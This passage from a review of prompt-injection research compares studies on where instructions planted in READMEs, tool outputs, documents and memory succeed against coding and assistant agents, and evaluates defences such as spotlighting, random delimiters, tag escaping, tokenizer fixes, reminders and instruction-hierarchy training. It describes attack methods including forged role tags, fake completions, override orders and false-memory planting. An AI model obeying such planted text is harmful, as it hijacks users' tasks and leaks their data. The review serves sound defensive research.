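| Same study, forged role tags | 6% | 7% | 20% | Probably, from start to end |
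| Huang and colleagues, Claude Code | 87.8% | 83.0% | 86.7% | No |
| Same study, OpenClaw | 73.3% | 66.7% | 59.6% | Unclear |

The last column contains estimates, because these studies do not report how many runs each figure is based on. The tool-use testbed has 120 combinations of task and goal, and each task exposes several surfaces. Even with only two surfaces per combination, or 240 runs per position, chance would rarely produce a gap larger than about 9 points, the margin of error, and the end beat the start by 11.7. The workflow testbed allows 200 runs per position, which gives a margin of about 4 points, slightly more than the observed gap of 3.4. In coding, the largest gap is 1.9 points, too small to distinguish from chance even with 1,000 runs per position. Many runs also share the same ten tasks, so the true margins are wider than these estimates.

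Guo and colleagues conclude that the end of a surface is consistently the most effective position, but only results from one testbed and one model, GPT-4o from 2024, support this. GPT-5.4 followed the injected instruction in only 0.3% of the tool-use runs, too few to show whether the end is also the most effective position against it.

In Day and colleagues' results, the drop from 8% to 2% for the plain instruction would exceed sampling error if they ran about 100 sessions per position. The rise from 6% to 20% for the tagged version would need only about 45. They ran 1,000 sessions per condition in another test on the same ten projects, so both changes are probably real. The single steps from 8% to 4% and from 6% to 7% are less certain.

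The differences between positions in Huang and colleagues' test are smaller than the spread reported around each figure, which reaches 43 points for OpenClaw. The quiz questions are also so short that the three positions lie only a few dozen words apart, with the "middle" falling between the question and its answer options. The attacker's phrasing mattered more, at least in Claude Code. A rule written as if the user were speaking got into memory 83.0% of the time, compared with 54.4% when it addressed the reader and 48.1% when it was impersonal.

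### Why the end suits some instructions and not others

Day and colleagues suggest that by the time an agent reaches a plain command at the end of a README, it has read enough to treat the whole file as documentation, whereas it has less context for judging a command at the start. Forged role tags make the command look like a new message instead of part of the file. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-120b described the tagged text as system instructions that it had to follow.

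Day and colleagues checked how the server encoded the tags and found ordinary tokens, not special ones, so the model was responding to what the text looked like. A forged end of message may also be more believable at the real end of the file, where no more documentation follows it. That would explain why the same tags made no difference at the start, but the experiment does not test it.

Differences in reading probably didn't cause this. Agents opened the README in roughly 75% to 86% of sessions under all six conditions. They may have missed the end of some long files, but that would lower the measured rate for both versions, and the rate for the tagged version rose.

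The form of the instruction could also reconcile these results with GPT-4o's tendency to follow injected instructions more often when they come at the end. The fixed attack that Guo and colleagues reproduce encloses the demand in markers and presents it as an important message from the user, so it is closer in form to Day and colleagues' tagged version than to their plain one. If an instruction already looks like a message from someone with authority, the model may well be more likely to follow it when it is the last thing the model reads before acting, as theories of recency would predict. Testing this would require running a plain and a disguised version at each position, on the same model and surfaces.

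### The first line and the first 15%

One result in the README study looks inconsistent with the rest. In the main experiment, which covered 100 projects, gpt-oss-120b obeyed about 39% of the instructions at the start of a README, counting only sessions in which it opened the file. In the position test, it obeyed 8% of plain instructions at the start and 6% of tagged ones. Day and colleagues do not comment on the gap.

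The smaller sample of projects cannot explain the poor results at the start in the position test. In a separate test on the same ten projects, an instruction at the start of the README succeeded in 25.7% of 1,000 sessions, even counting sessions in which the agent never opened the file. The tags cannot explain the results either. Day and colleagues describe the README instructions in their general setup as tagged, but the tagged version also did badly at the start in the position test.

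The definition of "start" may be the cause. The general setup puts the instruction on line 1, whereas the position test counts anything in the first 15% of the file as the beginning, which could be line 30 of a 200-line README. The model also obeyed about 40% of instructions on line 1 of source files, up to three directories deep, which fits this explanation. If this is right, moving an instruction a short way down from the first line reduces the attack's success more than moving it from there to the end. This remains a guess until someone tests both versions side by side.

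### When the agent reads the instruction

Agents read files and messages one after another, so an instruction's position also includes when the agent reads it. Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, used a language model to generate 28 simulated software environments and 87 tasks of about 16 steps each. They found that instructions succeeded more often when the agent could encounter them at an earlier step. Within a single tool response, instructions in later fields succeeded more often, which is consistent with GPT-4o's result in the tool-use testbed.

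These comparisons appear only in a chart, without figures or intervals in the text. With 87 tasks, a gap between two settings for one model would need to reach about 15 points to stand out clearly from chance. Moving the instruction to another step also puts it in a different field, returned by a different tool. The same study found that attacks succeeded much more often when the tool's output was free-form text than when it was in a structured format, JSON or YAML.

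To separate the effect of reading order from that of the surface, Guo and colleagues took one workflow task with four surfaces and wrote a version of the request for each of the 24 possible reading orders, for a total of 1,440 runs. GPT-5.4's conditional success rate was 6.8% when it read the injected surface first, and 3.5%, 5.4% and 4.9% when it read that surface second, third and fourth. The 95% intervals overlap heavily. By surface, the rate ranged from 1.4% for the issue tracker to 6.9% for Slack, and only the difference between those two is hard to attribute to chance.

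These findings conflict less than they appear to. The rates are so low that the intervals don't rule out the first surface being twice as dangerous as the last. Mou and colleagues used a much more effective attack, which succeeded about 59% of the time against GPT-5 in their main test. They also counted every run, including those in which the agent never reached the instruction. The agent is more likely to reach an instruction near the beginning, and then has more steps left to carry out the attacker's task.

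Getting the agent to read the text was also the main obstacle for instructions placed deep in a project. In Day and colleagues' tests, these instructions succeeded 38% of the time when they were two directories deep, 24% at three and 8.5% at four. Between the second and third levels, the model opened the file less often but was about as likely to obey it once it had. At the fourth level, both rates fell. AGENTS.md, a file of directions for coding agents, was the most successful location in the study. The software loads it automatically as part of the system text, so the agent always receives it and has good reason to treat it as authoritative.

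The number of jobs in a request had a clearer effect than the reading order. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, injections succeeded 23.8% of the time when the request contained one programming job, 12.2% with two or three, and 10.7% with four or five. The interval for single jobs does not overlap with the other two.

### Inside the document or in the prompt

In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) compared instructions hidden in a document with instructions appended to the user's prompt. They asked five models to produce industrial paperwork, such as safety summaries and customs forms, from supplier documents. The injected instructions told the models to falsify, omit or leak information, break the required format, or override the original request. Across 3,000 trials, the hidden instructions succeeded 57.0% of the time and the appended ones 73.2%.

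If each method had half the trials, this 16-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain, but it may reflect more than position. The hidden instruction was at a random point in the document, while the appended one came last and also appeared to come from the user. Models would be expected to follow what looks like a user's latest request. The gap was largest, at 22 points, for attacks that told the model to leave information out. It was nearly as large for overrides, where the success rate rose from 37% to 58%. Three small open models followed more than 80% of the attacks overall.

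The source of an instruction seems to matter a lot in Guo and colleagues' coding table. GPT-5.4 obeyed the instruction to copy the account file in 17% of runs when the instruction was in a README, and in every run when it was in the user's request. Huang and colleagues found a similar difference when they supplied the same quiz question and hidden rule in three forms. OpenClaw saved the rule 99.4% of the time from plain text, 67.2% from a PDF and 54.5% from an image. The rates for Claude Code were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%.

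They suggest that plain text goes straight into the agent's task, whereas PDFs and images usually arrive through a tool and the agent is more likely to treat them as untrusted. The agent may also misread some images. The form of delivery changed the results by 30 points or more, while the position within the question changed them by at most 14.

### A defence can move the weak spot

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) found the largest position effect, which conflicts with the other studies' findings. They attacked assistants that remember facts about their users. The attacker plants text in a document so that the assistant stores a false memory, such as a preference for a certain brand, and acts on it in later conversations.

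Their position test used a form of spotlighting as a defence. It placed markers around the document and, immediately after it, a reminder that the document was untrusted and should not by itself change the assistant's memory. The attack was adaptive and used imitation markers. Each figure in the table is the number of documents, out of 100, for which the assistant stored the false memory. "Preferences" are false facts about the user's tastes and beliefs, and "actions" are false rules about how the assistant should operate.

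| Model and kind of memory | Before the text | A quarter in | Middle | Three quarters in | After the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6, preferences | 6% | 61% | 58% | 53% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.6, actions | 0% | 16% | 12% | 14% | 2% |
| GPT-5.5, preferences | 3% | 8% | 8% | 7% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5, actions | 2% | 6% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

For Kimi K2.6, the advantage of the interior over both edges is far too large to be due to chance. The differences among its three interior positions could be due to chance, as could all the differences for GPT-5.5.

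The defence seems to create this pattern, rather than a general preference for the middle. In Pulipaka and colleagues' main experiment, which placed the attack right after the document and used no defence, Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences 95.0% of the time. An interior position could have raised that rate by at most 5 points, while the gap in the table is 50 or more. They also compared the end of the document with a random position in six open models, and describe no defence there. One model never stored the memory. The other five stored it in 42% of cases with the attack at the end and 38% with it at a random position, a difference within sampling error.

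Two features of the defence could make attacks more successful in the middle of the document. The reminder directly follows the document, so an attack at the end is right next to it. The attack's imitation markers may also be more convincing in the middle, where they can seem to close one document and open another, with the user speaking in between. At the edges, they would be next to the real markers. The reminder's position doesn't explain the low rates at the beginning, the point farthest from it. Moving the reminder, or removing the imitation markers, would show how much each contributes.

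How good a defence looks can therefore depend on where the test places the attack. With this defence, the adaptive attack succeeded against Kimi K2.6 on false preferences 3.2% of the time when it was in its usual place after the document, one of the better results in the study. The same kind of attack succeeded 61% of the time when it was placed a quarter of the way into the document.

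## Do delimiters and marked text help?

The defence in those memory tests, a pair of markers and a reminder, is a form of spotlighting, which means transforming untrusted text throughout, or enclosing it in delimiters, so that the model can tell where it came from. Spotlighting needs no retraining. The application changes the text before the model receives it, and the developer explains the change in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything marked this way.

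Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "spotlighting" in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* and described three forms of it. The table shows each form applied to the same harmless sentence.

| Form | What the model receives | What the developer explains |
|---|---|---|
| No marking | The shop opens at seven. | Nothing |
| Delimiting | «The shop opens at seven.» | The document lies between these two symbols |
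| Datamarking | The^shop^opens^at^seven. | A caret replaces every space in the document |
| Encoding | VGhlIHNob3Agb3BlbnMgYXQgc2V2ZW4u | The document is in base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols |

Delimiters mark only the two ends of a passage. In the middle of a 6,000-token web page, the nearest delimiter is about 3,000 tokens away. Datamarking and encoding change the whole text, so a fragment from the middle still carries a sign of where it came from.

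### The 2024 experiments

Hines and colleagues at Microsoft generated 1,000 documents containing variations on one attack, which told the model to forget its task and reply with a single keyword. They counted an attack as successful only if the model gave the keyword as its answer, so a summary that mentioned the strange instruction counted as a failure.

When asked to summarise documents, GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed instructions planted in them about 60% of the time. Adding a warning to the prompt made almost no difference by itself, but combining it with delimiters cut the rate by about half. In another comparison, datamarking reduced the rate from about 50% to 3.1%. When the task was to answer questions about the document, the rate with datamarking was 8.0% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 1.0% for GPT-4. Encoding gave the lowest rates for GPT-3.5-Turbo, at 0.0% on summaries and 1.8% on questions.

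Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them sharply because the model made decoding mistakes. This makes GPT-3.5-Turbo's near-zero attack rates under encoding less impressive, since a model that struggles to read the document will also struggle to read an attack hidden in it. GPT-4 handled encoding well on most of the tests, and Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models.

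Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters at all because, as Willison had pointed out, an attacker who learns the delimiter can type it. With datamarking, an attack written without spaces would receive no carets, so they suggest inserting marks at random points between tokens instead. Some encodings are also unsafe. ROT13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, undoes itself when applied twice, so an attacker could submit an instruction already in ROT13 and the application would turn it back into readable text. Hines and colleagues call base64 "one-way", which is inaccurate because anyone can decode it. They mean that an attacker can't control what the encoded text looks like, and the lack of spaces in base64 does make it hard to produce an ordinary sentence.

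These results are now mainly of historical interest because the models date from 2023 or earlier and the attack was conspicuous. In Fisher's later tests, models were much more likely to include a code word in an answer than to reply with only the code word. Hines and colleagues found the same trends when they also counted answers that the attack had affected in any way, but the attacker still demanded a keyword.

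### A label, or an obstacle to reading?

Google DeepMind's Gemini team tested denser marking on more realistic attacks. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the team inserted a control token after every eight characters of an incoming email, including the sender and subject. The attacker wanted the assistant to send out the user's passport number. The team used three automated methods to search for effective wordings against the undefended model, then tried these wordings on the model with marking. The table gives the success rate in per cent of each method's best wording, without and with marking.

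| Model | Actor Critic | Beam Search | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, email | 97.6 → 3.0 | 84.4 → 0.0 | 82.4 → 0.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, email | 98.2 → 33.4 | 99.4 → 3.4 | 87.8 → 8.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, calendar | 96.8 → 18.0 | 98.6 → 13.0 | 100.0 → 75.2 |

Beam Search adds strings of odd tokens to its attacks, while the other two methods use natural language. Marking the text helped every model against every method, but TAP's best wording still succeeded three times in four against the newest model. The task also changed from email to calendar entries between the two model generations, so the model may not be the only reason for that result.

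Gemini 1.5 Flash had excellent figures with marking, but it returned an empty answer in 67.8% of the Actor Critic runs and 44.4% of the TAP runs, compared with 7.8% and 5.6% without marking. An empty answer protects the passport number but leaves the user without a summary. Shi and colleagues consider this a minor concern because the application can show a standard message instead and harmless emails did not produce noticeably more empty answers.

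After varying the settings of their marking method, Shi and colleagues concluded that it works "primarily by interrupting the tokenization" of the attack. A control token in the middle of a word forces the tokenizer to divide that word differently, and the resulting pieces look less like an instruction. If so, the marks help more by making the attack harder to read than by labeling its source. The researchers therefore expect weak protection against attacks in Chinese or Japanese, where a single character can carry the meaning of a word, leaving nothing to split.

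This would explain the order of the 2024 results. Delimiters, which leave the words inside them intact, helped least, and base64, which leaves no word intact, helped most. However, the team does not publish the measurements behind its conclusion, and breaking up words doesn't always stop an attack. As a control in their study of forged role tags, Zhan and colleagues split ordinary words just after the forged tag into unusual pieces, adding 7 to 33 tokens. The attack's success rate fell by more than 3 points in only one of the four model families tested, Llama-3.1. The Gemini team's marks cut up the whole email and inserted foreign tokens, so the amount of disruption may matter. A clean test would insert the same marks with and without explaining them in the instructions. If the explanation made no difference, the marks would not be working as a label.

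A drawback of dense marking is that it adds many tokens to long inputs. Shi and colleagues estimate that it roughly doubles the number of tokens in the untrusted text, adding 100 to 200 for a typical tool result. For a 6,000-token web page, it would add about 6,000.

Measurements from 2026 vary just as widely. In the memory tests, delimiters and a reminder protected Kimi K2.6 well against an attack in one position but poorly in another. *Nothing Breaks* (2026) reports that a marking-based defence blocked 15 of 40 attempts to steer a model into a security downgrade, all of which had succeeded without a defence. A success rate for spotlighting would therefore mean little unless reported with the model, the attack's wording and its position.

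### Delimiters that an attacker cannot guess

Attackers can copy delimiters, so one remedy is to keep changing them. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, call their version polymorphic prompt assembling. For each request, the software picks a random pair of delimiters from a pool, places them around the untrusted text and names them in the instructions. To build the pool, the researchers started with 100 pairs, then repeatedly kept the most effective ones and had a model write variations, ending with 84 pairs.

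An attacker who knows a pool of N pairs and guesses once has a 1 in N chance of being right, or about 1.2% for a pool of 84. Attacks can also succeed after a wrong guess. Wang and colleagues combine the two possibilities, on the cautious assumption that a correct guess always succeeds:

chance of a breach = 1/N + (N − 1)/N × success rate after a wrong guess

With 84 pairs and a 5% success rate after a wrong guess, the overall chance of success is 1.2% + 98.8% × 5%, or about 6.1%. A larger pool would bring this closer to 5%, but never below it.

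The formula also allows only one guess per document, which favors the defender. An attacker could put all 84 closing delimiters in the same web page, so choosing a delimiter from a public pool gives only weak protection, although the model might detect such a long list as unusual.

Freshly generated random characters make a much better delimiter. A hexadecimal character has 16 possible values, so eight of them give 16⁸, or about 4.3 billion, combinations. Even a document with a million different guesses, too long for most context windows, would contain the right one only about once in 4,300 attempts. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, use 24 hexadecimal characters, which give about 8 × 10²⁸ combinations. They compute new characters for each request from the time, a session number and a random value.

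The experiments suggest that a delimiter's effectiveness depends on more than secrecy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, delimiters of ten or more characters did better than shorter ones, and explicit labels such as "BEGIN" helped. Attacks on emoji delimiters always succeeded at least 10% of the time. The wording of the directions mattered even more. With the same pool and GPT-3.5, attack success rates ranged from 21.2% to 94.6% across five versions of the directions. The best version stated plainly where the user's input began and ended, told the model to ignore instructions in it, and repeated the task in capitals. The worst declared a "valid input zone" and a "code red" for outside commands.

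The researchers ran 1,200 attacks five times on each of four models, with the best delimiters and directions in place. The attacks succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama-3.3-70B. These rates are low, but without the rates for the same attacks on an undefended assistant, it is unclear how much the delimiters helped.

Dorzhiev and Liu compared the pool with per-request delimiters. One attack, which combined altered spelling with an urgent tone, succeeded in 88 of 100 runs on Llama-3.3-70B with the pool and 38 of 100 with per-request delimiters. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, successes fell from 45 to 38, which could easily be chance. The large drop on Llama is puzzling because the attack was a fixed text that didn't copy a delimiter, so making delimiters harder to guess should not have affected it. The likelier cause seems to be that per-request delimiters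 look different from those in the pool, since they always have a long string of characters and a clear label.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tests a defence that adds a random string to the names of the fields in a tool's output. Attack success stayed between 0% and 3% even when the attacker had guessed the string correctly. If a correct guess doesn't help the attacker, the protection must come from something other than keeping the string secret.

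Models can also reveal their delimiters. When an attack included an instruction to repeat the boundary text, the model did so in every run, whether the delimiters came from the pool or were generated for that request. An attacker can use a leaked pair from the pool whenever the software reuses it, but a per-request pair is no use by the time anyone reads it.

### Forgery and persuasion

An unguessable delimiter guarantees only that the attacker can't write the exact string that closes the document. An ordinary program could therefore always find the document's true end by searching for that string. A language model only infers the boundary, so a rough imitation of the delimiter may mislead it. The attacker may also not need to imitate a boundary at all, since Willison's false summary worked without one.

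*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that marking text cannot guarantee security by itself. It treats marking as any reversible change to the text, so two different texts never become the same marked text. For any possible model, there is then another that reacts to the marked text as the first reacts to the original. If the first would leak a secret after reading an attack, the second would leak it after reading the marked version. Marking therefore makes the system secure only if one assumes that the model never obeys marked text, and inspecting the surrounding software cannot confirm this. The proof covers every possible model, including some that nobody would build, so marking may still help in practice.

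Suppose the planted comment on the web page gives no command and only claims that one shop has the lowest prices and an excellent returns policy. A perfect delimiter marks the comment as coming from outside, but the model already has that information, and a user who asks where to buy something wants it to use outside sources. *PARSE* (2026) similarly argues that spotlighting gives the model no useful signal when an injection imitates the document's own content.

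Knowing where text came from also doesn't tell a model what that source has the authority to decide. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for building tests of injection attacks, uses this authority to distinguish ordinary data from injections. A company that sends a bill may determine the amount due, so a changed amount on its own bill is ordinary data. A job applicant may describe their qualifications but may not tell the recruiter's assistant to hire them. Both the bill and the application would arrive inside the same delimiters, so the model has to judge which statements exceed their author's authority.

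In the security-downgrade tests, the model followed none of 20 direct orders to ignore its previous instructions, but it complied all 40 times when the same downgrade was presented as plausible engineering advice. Marking the text helped, reducing compliance to 25 out of 40, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time.

Training can make a delimiter more effective than instructions can. *LTBD* (2026) trains the delimiters themselves, and forging them raised attack success on Qwen2.5-7B from 0.00% to only 0.48%.

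### Escaping and the Handlebars study

An application can also delete forged role tags before the input reaches the model, or escape them by replacing the characters that mark them as tags. Web developers have long escaped untrusted text so that browsers don't treat it as part of a page's code, and the practice carried over to some tools for building prompts.

Handlebars, one of these tools, fills slots in a fixed text. Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, a toolkit for building AI applications, uses it as the default prompt format. Its standard slot applies HTML escaping, which replaces angle brackets, quotation marks and a few other characters with codes. A second kind of slot inserts the text unchanged. In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) checked which role tags survive the standard slot and then ran 5,760 trials on four models. The table shows the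 percentage of trials in which GPT-4o mini abandoned its task and printed the attacker's code word, with unchanged and escaped text.

| Forged markers | Made from | Markers that survive | Unchanged → escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, plain instruction | – | – | 88 → 90 |
| Markdown headings | Hash signs | All | 88 → 88 |
| "Human:" and "Assistant:" | Words and colons | All | 100 → 100 |
| Llama 2 tags | Square and angle brackets | One third | 33 → 0 |
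| ChatML, OpenAI's published format | Angle brackets | None | 15 → 10 |
| Llama 3 tags | Angle brackets | None | 56 → 12 |
| XML tags | Angle brackets | None | 94 → 75 |

HTML escaping stops only the markers that use characters it escapes. It escapes angle brackets because they have a special meaning in web pages, but it leaves hash signs and colons unchanged. Each percentage comes from 16 scenarios run three times. The drop for Llama 3 tags, equivalent to 9 scenarios falling to 2, is unlikely to be chance, but the drop for XML tags, from 15 to 12, could be.

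Escaping would not hinder a sensible attacker on this model, because the "Human:" and "Assistant:" labels worked every time in either slot and an instruction with no markers worked about nine times in ten. The choice of model mattered far more than the slot. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 mini obeyed in more than 90% of trials overall with either slot, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed.

Rashidi sent each prompt as a single user message to a hosted model, so the tags arrived as ordinary text. Escaping would probably make a larger difference on a server that turns typed tags into special tokens, but developers would need to escape the markers in their model's chat template rather than HTML's.

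### Encoding text so that it cannot produce special tokens

Deleting or escaping suspicious strings also damages legitimate text. For example, a programmer who asks an assistant to explain a chat template will include role tags in the question. The study of agent data injection found that removing every character that could serve as a delimiter broke web addresses and file paths, which agents need.

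A cleaner solution is to stop the tokenizer from turning typed role tags into special tokens. Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, found that the tokenizers of all 256 popular chat models they examined do this by default. The usual option for preventing it still left 56.6% exposed, partly because of the gap in tool markers that Zhan and colleagues also found.

The fix is to encode the template and the messages separately. The software writes the template's special tokens directly as numbers. It encodes everything else with a copy of the tokenizer that lacks the table linking strings to those numbers, so nothing a person types can produce a special token. Yang and colleagues tried 16,415 altered spellings of the tags. By default, 27.3% of them produced a special token, and 5.1% still did with the usual option. None did with the new method.

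The model also receives every character of the original message. In a test that asked models to copy, count or edit role tags in a passage, average accuracy rose from 8.5% with ordinary tokenization to 59.9%. Deleting the tags gave 2.2%, and replacing their characters with look-alikes gave 24.1%.

The effect on attacks was less uniform. Yang and colleagues put the same injected instruction into user messages with different forged markers. The table gives average success rates in per cent for five open models. The last row covers only the two models whose templates have a tool role.

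| Forged structure | Default | Tags deleted | New encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 62.2 | 62.4 |
| Misspelt role tags | 93.0 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| New user turn | 99.9 | 74.6 | 92.8 |
| New system turn | 46.9 | 64.5 | 68.0 |
| New tool result | 33.1 | 34.0 | 7.4 |

Forged user turns worked almost as well without special tokens, and when the tags were written in ordinary tokens, misspelt ones worked about as well as correct ones. Edelman and colleagues also report that role tags in ordinary tokens often fool models, especially when the text that follows reads like a real request. Forged system turns worked better without special tokens. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the instruction's location, because it then stays inside the real user message, which the model is meant to answer.

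The developer's directions probably explain much of the difference between this result and that of Zhan and colleagues, who found that changing the encoding stopped many attacks on most models. In the table, the directions only stated the task, and a plain instruction already worked 62% of the time. When Yang and colleagues added one sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data, the plain instruction's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B fell to 4.1%, but a forged turn with special tokens still succeeded 98.3% of the time. The new encoding reduced that to 50.0%. On Ministral-3-8B, the corresponding figures were 0.0%, 99.0% and 23.3%.

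On these two models, a forged special token cancelled a warning that otherwise worked almost perfectly. This is a strong reason to fix the encoding before relying on delimiters or directions, even though the fix stops few attacks on its own. The warning stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B but none on gpt-oss-20b. Correct encoding may help less in longer tasks. On AgentDojo, Zhan and colleagues measured a difference of 10.3 points for Qwen3-8B and 6.8 for Qwen3-32B.

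### Repeating the task after the untrusted text

The sandwich defence relies on position and doesn't change the untrusted text. *RAISED* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the software adds a user message after every tool result to remind the model of its original task. The untrusted text then lies between two copies of the user's request, and the model reads the second copy just before acting. The amount of added text grows with the number of tool calls, so an agent with a 25-token request and 40 tool calls would receive at least 1,000 extra tokens.

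The Gemini team's experiments support the idea that a defence works better after the untrusted text. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, an attack succeeded 98.4% of the time with no defence and 98.2% when a description of prompt injection came before the email. Moving the description after the email reduced the rate to 63.4%, and adding an example of how to resist an attack reduced it to 19.8%. The best version placed before the email only reduced it to 89.6%. Placing the defence after the email also made summaries of harmless emails worse, lowering their automatic quality score from 0.29 to as low as 0.12.

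On Gemini 2.0, the three attack methods succeeded 0.2% to 5.8% of the time when a warning followed the retrieved text, compared with 34.4% to 67.6% when a description and examples came before that text. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the warning told the model not to reveal private information, and revealing it was the attacker's goal. Shi and colleagues note that such a warning could also stop users from deliberately sharing their own data.

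Neither experiment repeated the user's task, as the sandwich defence does. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested that defence on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 60.9% of its users' tasks with no defence, 66.2% with delimiters and 69.9% with the repeated request. The gain came mostly from office work such as email and calendars, where the completion rate rose from 50.2% to 76.5%. The rate did not change for Slack tasks.

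These figures measure utility, and an agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's. They also understate what a defence could achieve, because some of AgentDojo's injections overwrite information the user's task requires, such as the contents of a bill, and no reminder can restore it.

A sandwich helps most when the attacker tries to replace the user's task, because the reminder then contradicts the attack. It helps less when the attacker only adds to the task. If a planted comment says that every good summary of the page should mention a certain shop, a reminder to summarise the page doesn't conflict with it. The *PARSE* paper also points out that the defence, like spotlighting, depends on the model attributing the injection to the document. If the model attributes it to the user instead, the reminder may look like a second request, and a helpful assistant would try to carry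 out both.

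## Can training teach a model to obey only trusted text?

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples. It changes the model itself, whereas delimiters, marks and reminders depend on the model to interpret them correctly. Developers use fine-tuning to teach models a ranking of roles called the instruction hierarchy.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed this ranking in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They compare a language model to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, because a stranger's text has as much power over private data and tools as the developer's. Their remedy is to add levels of access, as in a real operating system, so that the model follows the instruction from the higher-ranked role when two conflict.

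Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on synthetic conflicts between three levels of instructions, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a web page that contains a stray command, and the right answer would be the summary alone. The training combined supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

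Ordinary chat data teaches the same lesson less deliberately. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that assistants in recorded conversations nearly always follow the system message. It adds that once a model has learned to give privileged tags more weight, an attacker gains more by getting text labelled with one, so the software has to label every message correctly.

### Whose instruction wins?

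*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models follow the ranking at all when instructions conflict. Each case paired two demands that a program can check but no answer can satisfy together, such as at least 10 sentences and fewer than 5. One demand was in the system message, and the other was in the user's message with a harmless task, such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. Combining 100 tasks, six kinds of conflict and both ways of assigning the demands gave 1,200 cases.

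The table shows the percentage of answers that satisfied the required demand. In the last column, the demands were numbered, and a sentence in the user's message specified which number took priority.

| Model | One demand, no conflict | System against user | The same, numbered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 53.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 52.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 79.7 |
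| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 80.7 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 75.1 |

Each demand in a pair came from the system half the time. A model that ignored roles and always satisfied the demand it preferred would therefore score a little under 50%, about the same as the two GPT models. All six models did prefer lowercase to capitals, and at least 10 sentences to fewer than 5, when there was no indication of which demand had priority. The Qwen and Llama models scored too low to have simply ignored roles, so they mostly satisfied either the user's demand or neither demand.

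Some evidence suggests that roles did affect GPT-4o's answers. In the 12.0% of answers that mentioned the conflict, it followed the user's demand only 0.7% of the time, though it satisfied neither demand about half the time. Geng and colleagues attribute this to hierarchy training.

The last column shows that the models can apply a ranking stated in words. For all six, the statement worked better in the user's message than in the system message, which is a concern because an attacker could write such a statement too. Fine-tuning helped less reliably. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on four kinds of conflict and tested it on the other two, and the gains were uneven even though the tasks stayed the same.

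These models date from 2024, and conflicting instructions from a developer and a user about capital letters are not an attack. Tool output has much less authority than a user, and models may follow that distinction more reliably. In *SecAlign*, Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) put an order to ignore previous instructions into the output of a dummy tool, and GPT-4o mini obeyed it only 1% of the time. OpenAI reportedly trained that model on the hierarchy, but it did no better than chance in the table above. Resisting one familiar attack is therefore little evidence of how well a model has learned the whole ranking.

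### StruQ: reserved delimiters and planted instructions

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) has a narrower goal. Its model receives a prompt from the developer and data from anyone else, and should never follow an instruction in the data.

A program first marks each section by placing three reserved tokens before it. These stand for a mark, a word such as "instruction" or "input", and a colon. Each reserved token starts with the learned vector of the ordinary token it replaces, and the two vectors then diverge during training. In tests, random starting vectors made the model's answers noticeably worse.

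The program then deletes any string in the data that would produce a reserved token, and repeats this until nothing changes, because a deletion can create a new copy of the string. Removing "END" from "EENDND", for example, leaves "END". The filter also deletes double hash marks, which attackers could use to imitate the mark, so a page written in Markdown loses its subheading markers.

The last step is fine-tuning. The researchers start with a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions, and a public collection of instructions with good answers. They leave half of the examples alone. In a quarter, they append another example's instruction to the data. In the remaining quarter, they add a fake completion, made of invented delimiters, a false answer and then the other example's instruction. The correct answer always responds to the prompt and ignores whatever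 the researchers planted. (The false answer has to differ from the correct one, or the model learns to copy its input.)

Because the planted instructions come from the same collection as the real ones, the model can't tell them apart by content and has to use their position. Chen and colleagues suspect that this explains their advantage over BIPIA, an earlier defence whose training used specially written malicious instructions. BIPIA reduced the success rate of an attack that orders the model to ignore earlier instructions from 39% to 5% on its own test set, but only from 67% to 54% on Chen and colleagues' test set. It also halved the model's score for helpful answers.

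They tested StruQ on 208 examples, each with an instruction at the end of the data to print one particular word. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, without and with StruQ.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 6 → 0 | 5 → 0 |
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 12 → 0 | 11 → 0 |
| Fake completion, unrelated delimiters | 29 → 0 | 71 → 0 |
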